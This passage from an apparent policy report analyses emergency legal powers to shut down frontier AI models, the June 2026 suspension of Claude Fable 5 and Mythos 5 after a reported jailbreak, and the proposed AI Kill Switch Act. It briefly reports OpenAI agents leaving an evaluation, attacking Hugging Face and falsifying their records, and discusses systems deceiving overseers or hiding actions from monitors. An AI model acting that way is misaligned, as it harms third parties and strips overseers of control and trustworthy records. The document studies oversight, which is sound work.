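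A US court has allowed the government to stop software that had spread to other people's machines. In April 2011, the Justice Department asked a federal court in Connecticut for a restraining order against the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of infected computers that stole financial information. The government argued that the operators were committing fraud and illegally intercepting communications. The court let it replace the servers controlling the network and send the infected machines a command that stopped the program. A similar order could work against an AI agent that relies on a few servers, but an agent with no central control might not have a stop command that the government could send.

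Losing control of an AI system could itself make it harder to request a court order. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Falsified logs would make it hard to write the sworn statement that a judge needs.

Courts can also end a government order. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designation on March 9 and obtained a preliminary injunction on March 26. Seventeen days is fairly quick for a lawsuit, but it is a long time for a company to have its product switched off.

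### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were written for frontier AI, but none of them gives an official the power to stop a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. The Illinois law will also require independent audits from 2028.

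These reports could give officials the evidence they need to go to court. A state attorney general can already seek an injunction under consumer protection or public nuisance law, and could fine a developer that fails to report. But a report that arrives after 72 hours, let alone 15 days, is usually too late to help officials decide whether to begin a stop, though it can help them decide whether to continue one. California proposed emergency shutdown rules in November 2026, but they were not yet law, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

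### The European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act provides the clearest existing power to remove a general-purpose model from use. The European Commission can, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the act's requirements.

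The act sets out steps leading to such a request. The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents, then evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. Before requesting a measure, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

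The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation only when the Commission asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk. Because the article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, the Commission could argue that it may ask for a withdrawal straight away in an emergency. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond, but the act includes an exception for urgent cases, taken from EU product safety rules. A determined Commission might act within days, but weeks seem more likely because it would be relying on a disputed reading of a new law.

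A developer might also refuse, since Article 93 provides only for a request. Ignoring it can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a large company, but collecting the fine takes a separate procedure, during which the model may keep running. Article 93 sets no time limit for a withdrawal and does not describe what evidence would end one, so a developer that wanted it lifted would have to persuade the Commission or go to the EU's courts.

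The act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 would probably not have covered the research model behind OpenAI's July incident. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left Article 93 unchanged and did not address these problems. It concentrated on delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and also gave the AI Office more control over products built on a developer's own model.

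National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system (not the model inside it) if the system presents a risk and breaks the rules. They can set a deadline of up to 15 working days, and can restrict the system themselves if the company does not comply.

The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, deals more directly with urgency. It lets the Commission order interim measures against a very large online platform or search engine if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of a breach. The order must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. Such an order could cover Grok as a feature of X, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform, but not a model that a company sells directly to hospitals or banks.

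Data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023. A lead authority normally coordinates cases that affect several EU countries, but in exceptional circumstances another national authority can act at once on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, to issue an urgent decision within two weeks. The time limit and the second decision-maker are sensible, but the authority must find a threat to people's data rights, and a model that helps somebody make a pathogen may not present one.

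### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no law that lets an official stop a frontier model because it is dangerous. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot order developers to withdraw them. In urgent cases the data protection regulator can require a company to comply with an enforcement notice within 24 hours, but only if the company has breached data protection law.

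In an emergency, ministers can use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers war, terrorism and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of communications, energy or the money supply, and a rogue agent could cause any of these. If the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough, ministers can make regulations that prohibit specified activities or allow officials to seize property. Such regulations could require a company to shut down a model or a data centre. The regulations lapse quickly unless replaced, and Parliament can end them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a minister who used it in an AI incident would have no precedent to follow.

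The UK's emergency planning is also general. Under its crisis manual, the Amber Book, one department leads the response to each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in a central committee when an incident is serious enough. The manual sets out who coordinates the response but gives no one new powers over AI developers.

China has included AI safety in its national emergency response plan since 2025, alongside risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan assigns responsibilities within the government. Officials can give orders to companies under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which allow regulators to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules set no maximum length for a suspension. They also let the internet regulator arrange for technical measures against services from abroad.

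These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a laboratory uses only for research. The Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Such restrictions could isolate a data centre, but they would also severely disrupt communications for everyone nearby. In practice, Chinese officials may get a company to comply without invoking either law.

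No government can use these powers to shut down a model on another country's territory. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported. The channel allows the two governments to exchange information but gives neither the power to stop anything.

### Fast powers and powers written for AI

The speeds in the table are estimates wherever the law sets no timetable.

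| Power | Who can use it, and on what finding | Speed | Can it stop a privately run model? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Commerce Department; risk of use by foreign military intelligence, under the regulation used in June | Immediate | Foreign access only, and the law is unclear for models used online | No time limit; Commerce or a court |
| US emergency economic powers | President; national emergency over a largely foreign threat | Hours | Only transactions with a foreign interest | President or a court, or when the emergency ends |
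| Defense Production Act | President; needs of national defence | Days | Indirectly, by reallocating computing capacity; untested | No general time limit for an order; the president or a court |
| Section 706, wire networks | President; state or threat of war | Hours | Perhaps by cutting its network connection | Six months after the war or threat, at the latest |
| CISA emergency directive | CISA; substantial threat to federal systems | Hours | No, only its use by civilian agencies | CISA closes it |
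| US temporary restraining order | Federal judge; a valid legal claim and immediate, irreparable harm | Hours to days | Yes | 14 days if made without notice, unless extended |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No official has a power to stop a model | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission; measure is necessary and appropriate | Probably weeks | Yes, if it is on the EU market | No time limit; the Commission or EU courts |
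| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission; likely breach and urgent risk to users | Days to weeks | Only as part of a designated platform or search engine | On a set date, unless renewed |
| EU urgent data protection order | National authority; urgent threat to data rights | Days | Only where it processes personal data, and in one country | Three months, at most |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers; serious emergency and insufficient existing law | Hours to days | Probably; untested | Short time limit; ministers or Parliament |
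| China's generative AI rules | Regulators; serious or uncorrected violation | No timetable | Only a service offered to the public | No time limit; regulators |

Most powers that take effect within hours were not written for AI, while AI-specific laws mostly require reports or lead to slow decisions. China's rules come closest to being both fast and specific to AI, but they don't cover internal research.

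Using a law written for another purpose also makes it harder to end the order well. The official has to make the finding that law requires, even if the real worry is different. An order based on foreign military intelligence does not establish which fault the developer must repair, and an order based on data rights may end while the AI system still has a dangerous ability.

The largest gap is in unreleased models, which export letters and Article 93 barely cover. If OpenAI had refused to stop its research model in July, a US judge could have ordered the company to stop it, but Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until OpenAI told it on July 20.

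## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The is-informed letter of June 12, 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone within five hours of receiving it.

### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected cyber-defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

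Accounts of Friday differ. An official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. Eastern Time call in which officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not explain. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

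Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

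### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both. But export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Anthropic also needed a licence to provide the models to a French student in Texas or to its own foreign employees.

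Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, because an IP address shows only roughly where someone is. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because serving even one foreigner risked prosecution, while cutting off Americans risked only complaints.

Officials can hardly have been surprised, since they had asked Anthropic to take both models down hours before the letter arrived. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and chose export controls because Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it completely. The earlier request supports this reading but does not prove it. If it is right, officials worded the order to fit what export law seemed to allow, and its practical effect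 was closer than its wording to what they wanted.

The order's wording also fit the danger poorly. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy, but the order would not have affected his access if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. Barring foreign staff may also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, as Rozenshtein warned at the time.

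The June 26 letter avoided the nationality problem. Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list. A similar annex on June 12 could have let American cyber-defenders keep Mythos throughout the suspension, because Anthropic had released it only to partners it already knew. Officials who draft an emergency order should ask the company how it would comply, even if they have only ten minutes.

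### The dispute over the bypass

Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, to make Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic considered the finding narrow and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company concluded that the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work, which Fable's filters block as a precaution.

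These were a company's tests of its own product, but outside experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Many signatories may not have seen Amazon's research, so Moussouris's opinion is more useful.

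Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company did not mention the exploit code until June 30. The code doesn't undermine the comparison with other models, but it makes the officials' alarm easier to understand.

Officials described a much worse problem, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That would have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that as far as it knew the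 government had received only one potential jailbreak.

A better argument for the order rests on what the model can do, however serious this particular bypass was. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can act only when the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can act whenever the model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer, a policy strategist, takes the second seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the second approach could justify stopping almost any of them. It also doesn't explain why officials acted against Anthropic and left comparable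 models alone, unless they believed that Fable could do more.

The administration also blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, is scathing about the government's process but thinks the company brushed off the warning. In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026), he advises saying yes when officials ask for a review of the safeguards. A company's attitude is relevant to whether the government needs an order, since a cooperative developer can act without one, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

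It is also unclear whether the bypass was the main reason. A source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over Mythos access for a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic says the company had already cut that organisation off without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If the main concern was access to Mythos, repairing Fable's filters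 would not have addressed it.

### The legal basis

Lutnick applied the order worldwide, although the military-intelligence regulation he cited covers only listed countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but considers a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

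Commerce could reply that an order limited to hostile countries would have added little, because Anthropic already barred users in China and agents of hostile countries could have posed as customers elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument for a broad order, but Lutnick did not make it in the letter.

The letter's other legal ground was the section on emerging technologies, which had apparently never been the basis for an order. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public comment process that the section requires and, if not, on what authority it had skipped that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

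Under Secretary Kessler confirmed in his July testimony that this order had not gone through interagency review, which he considered unnecessary for is-informed letters. His explanation may suffice for the regulation on military intelligence, but it does not answer the House members' question about emerging technologies.

Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, though the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But if its evaluation had already shown an unacceptable risk,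 it is hard to see why nobody stopped the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable, though another source close to the company told Axios only that the government did not object.

Even if Commerce followed the right procedure, it may have lacked the power to control remote use of a model. The bureau's old advisory opinions that it lacked this power were still on its website in June, and companies had relied on them for years. An agency can change its interpretation, but it is harsh to do so in a letter that threatens one company with criminal penalties that same evening. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text became public, found the legal framework at least plausible. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after a customer sued, before a court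 had ruled on any of these questions.

The government also kept the letter private. Users learned of it from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict dealings with specific foreign customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. Secrecy makes sense when a customer might rush to buy before the rule arrives, but much less when an order removes a product from the whole public. Commerce had good reason not to publish the jailbreak, but it could have explained what kind of threat it saw and what Anthropic had to do about it, as Just Security urged.

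### What the suspension cost

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had a weaker substitute. Fable had also been out for less than four days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their products around it, and the same order six months later would have done far more damage.

The open letter focused more on security, arguing that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were only months behind. This was presumably the most serious effect of withdrawing Mythos, which was meant to help organisations find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

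The suspension fell into a gap in business customers' contracts. Suppliers typically give credits for short outages, and customers may be able to terminate if a service disappears for good, but 18 days fits neither case. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recommends clauses that deal specifically with government orders, including help with moving to another model. It also notes that customers had no say and received no notice, because Commerce and Anthropic settled everything between themselves.

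Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to rely more on its own AI, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, lists encryption, commercial satellites and night-vision equipment among the technologies where strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives. But he also thinks weak controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clear solution.

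Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how much the suspension cost.

### How the order ended

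The letter of June 12 applied "until further notice", and Commerce published no conditions for lifting it. Officials speaking anonymously suggested several conditions that were hard to reconcile. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Others reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic could not harden the government's computers or build a perfect filter, so it worked on fixing the bypass and improving its relationship with the administration.

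To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks suspicious requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would block techniques Anthropic doesn't yet know about. Reinsch doubts that any technical fix of this kind will last.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, especially in routine coding and debugging. A lawyer writing in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* found Fable "even touchier than before" after its return. That is one user's impression, but Anthropic expected this and promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

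CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued the order. According to Anthropic, the government researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to attribute the lifting of the order to the new classifier alone. This does not prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

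Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. This order made sense because Mythos is protected mainly by limiting who may use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic published a longer list of its own, which includes giving officials early access to new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded to get its models back. But much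 of it has little to do with repairing Fable, and an order that doesn't state the conditions for lifting it gives the government a chance to ask for other things.

Lutnick said publicly that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the risks that the models "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's executive order of June 2 had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter defines neither condition and promises Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

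### The five parts of the June order

The order worked quickly. Commerce stopped both models on the day it decided to, and the company obeyed. The order's weaknesses are in the other requirements of an emergency power.

The trigger was so broad that officials never had to choose between the bypass, Chinese access and Anthropic's attitude as their reason for acting. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the system. Such scores would give officials and companies specific criteria to debate on the first day. But under the first criterion, an ability matters less if other models have it, and Hoefer's two approaches differ on whether it should. The government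 should not leave the choice between those approaches to companies that sell AI models.

The Commerce Department formally held the power, but Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, and White House officials took part in the calls. The House members had to ask who could decide to restore access. No independent person reviewed the order, which made it harder to dismiss the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

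A narrower measure was probably available. Fable already sent many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have temporarily widened the filter that selected them to catch anything resembling Amazon's technique. A crude filter would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model while engineers trained a better filter. Officials had initially asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, so they might have accepted a wider filter if the company had offered it on Friday afternoon.

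The missing time limit mattered most for Fable. A temporary restraining order issued without notice on June 12 would normally have expired by June 26, and the government would have had to present its evidence at a hearing to keep Fable off the market after that. Under the letter, the government could wait, and Anthropic had to persuade the department that had issued the letter.

On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier in June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic,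 arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it.

Amodei's proposal would have required better evidence than the government showed in June. But a third-party assessment can take days or weeks, and a serious jailbreak can spread in hours. A law based on the proposal would also have to specify what officials may do while they wait for the assessment, and what happens to the model if the assessment is never completed.

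## Proposed laws for emergency shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model without waiting for an outside assessment. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. Large AI companies would have to keep a working way to shut down their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The published text is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the drafters cannot have had that attack in mind.

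### Who would have to keep a switch

The act covers a company that operates an expensive AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through an online service. A system counts as expensive if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

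A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could therefore fall under the act. A developer that publishes its model's weights and earns little from hosting them probably would not. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the act becoming law and every year after that, considering factors such as the burden on small businesses and how companies make their weights available. The Secretary, who would also issue the orders, could greatly change which companies the act covers.

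The Secretary would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. Breaking these rules could cost up to $2 million a day.

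*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the act as establishing a graduated response and requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems as well. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives is weaker, since the Secretary only has to consider requiring graduated measures when writing the rules. These measures include throttling, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary could consider them, require only the basic switch, and still comply with the act. An official facing a moderate incident might then find that the company had built only that switch.

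CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies may need a working switch three months before they get any guidance on building one.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
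- Concealment, by the system, of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The exemption is sensible because testers try to provoke this behaviour, and companies would test less if succeeding could lead to a shutdown order.

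The government could meet the incident requirement without waiting for a disaster, because only the second kind of incident involves any harm. An agent that hides a single action from its monitor, even a trivial one, would be enough. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in July. If models behave at all like this in ordinary use, a Secretary who wanted to issue an order could usually find a qualifying incident easily.

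The requirement comes too late, however, in cases of misuse. Suppose somebody gets past a model's filters and obtains a workable design for a pathogen. The model has done what its user asked and has not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, so the Secretary would have no power to act until the pathogen had killed ten people or done $100 million of damage.

The Secretary can give orders only after something has already happened, which some of the act's supporters seem to have missed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the act for letting the government intervene when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part on graduated measures that companies might have to build.

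### The order and its clock

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto it. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may use any of the four required capabilities, and the wording leaves room for other measures, such as a rollback.

As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system ran. It must also confirm that it has carried out the order and notify users and operators as far as it can. Notifying users is an improvement on June's private letter. CISA then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

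The Secretary must also report to Congress on the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company involved. The act sets no deadline for this report and doesn't require a later report on whether the stop is still necessary. Nonpublic information that the company submits would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The table shows how these could add up if the company defied the order from the start and petitioned at the last moment.

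| Time since the order | What the act provides | Maximum penalties so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect | None |
| 48 hours | Last chance to petition the Secretary; the order stays in force | $40 million |
| 7 days | Latest date for the Secretary's answer; silence counts as refusal | $140 million |
| 10 days | Nothing | $200 million |
| 60 days | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, for review | $1.2 billion |

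A company that only just meets the revenue threshold could lose a year of that revenue to penalties in 25 days. But the Secretary can impose a penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which may take much longer than the emergency. The faster way to deal with defiance is to refer the company to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal judge to enforce the order.

The penalties also have a gap, because a "technical defect that results in a violation" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed on the day it was needed, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September, although the clause was presumably meant for small mistakes in paperwork or engineering. A company could neglect its switch, fail to stop a dangerous model, and owe nothing if it repaired the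 switch within the 30 days. The drafters could fix this by limiting the exception to defects that a company finds before it receives an order.

The 48-hour deadline for petitioning is much too short. In June, Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce and test its new filter. A company will usually have to petition before it knows what went wrong. If its engineers discover on the fourth day that the alarm was false, or finish a repair on the twentieth, the act doesn't allow a second petition. The company can write to the Secretary, but it may not get an answer.

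A company can go to court without first petitioning the Secretary. Federal appeals courts can usually pause an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the text removes that power. But the court would mainly decide whether the Secretary had good grounds for the order when issuing it, which is of little help to a company whose model was dangerous then but has since become safe.

Neither the order nor the power to issue it has an expiry date, and the act contains no test for lifting the order. A company could reasonably argue that the proportionality requirement supplies one, since keeping a repaired model off is hardly proportionate. But the act applies that requirement to the Secretary's decision to issue the order and doesn't mention later decisions to keep it. After 60 days, the company would also have lost its right to make this argument under the act.

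### Applying the act to OpenAI and Anthropic

Lieu's office claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face attack and the advanced hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text supports this claim only partly for OpenAI and hardly at all for Anthropic.

To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from it. If the phrase refers to one particular model, OpenAI was not covered for the research model that caused most of the trouble there, because that model was for internal use and earned nothing. If it refers to expensive AI systems in general, OpenAI's income from ChatGPT makes it a covered company, and the proposed law would apply to an incident involving any of its expensive models.

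The broader reading is more convincing because the narrower one would defeat the act's purpose. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Under the narrower reading, a company could release an extremely dangerous model in January and stay outside the act until the following year. Congress can't have wanted that, but a company facing an order would certainly argue for the narrower reading. One more sentence in the definitions would remove the ambiguity.

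OpenAI could also have relied on the testing exemption, since its agents were taking part in an evaluation. The text requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they attacked Hugging Face, but the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the act does not define. OpenAI could say that ExploitGym was structured testing from start to finish. The government could reply that nobody had designed a test in which agents break into another company, so the break-in happened outside the test even though the agents were still working on it. The government would probably win, but OpenAI's lawyers could delay an order by disputing the point.

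The agents were trying to solve the tasks OpenAI had given them, but by means OpenAI had not intended, so a strict reader might also conclude that they never pursued an unintended goal. This reading is less likely because the definition's examples include altering safety restrictions and subverting monitoring, which are also means. The Secretary could instead rely on concealment, given the falsified records.

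Even on the readings most favourable to it, the government might have learned of the incident too late. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4. By then the attack had been over for three weeks and OpenAI had shut down the last known copy of the research model. A shutdown order would have mattered only if OpenAI had refused to stop.

Anthropic's case involves a bypassed safeguard and no known damage. Fable had not resisted a shutdown, and nobody accused it of hiding anything. To call this a loss of control, the Secretary would have to argue that Fable pursued a goal Anthropic did not intend when it did work that Anthropic's filters should have blocked. But a model that follows its user's instructions is under that user's control. Fable also didn't alter its own restrictions; Amazon's researchers found a way around them. Anthropic could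 add that the researchers' work was a form of testing.

The Secretary would therefore probably have had no power to stop Fable in June. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to do so, and that use was awkward. But the act lacks the trigger that would have made the export law unnecessary, and it leaves the department free to use an is-informed letter again.

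Congress could close this gap by adding a fifth kind of incident, such as a tested bypass that gives the public a specified dangerous ability. That would let officials act before anyone is hurt. It would also reopen the June argument over how dangerous a bypass has to be, so the new trigger should have a short time limit and a quick independent check.

### California's recommendations

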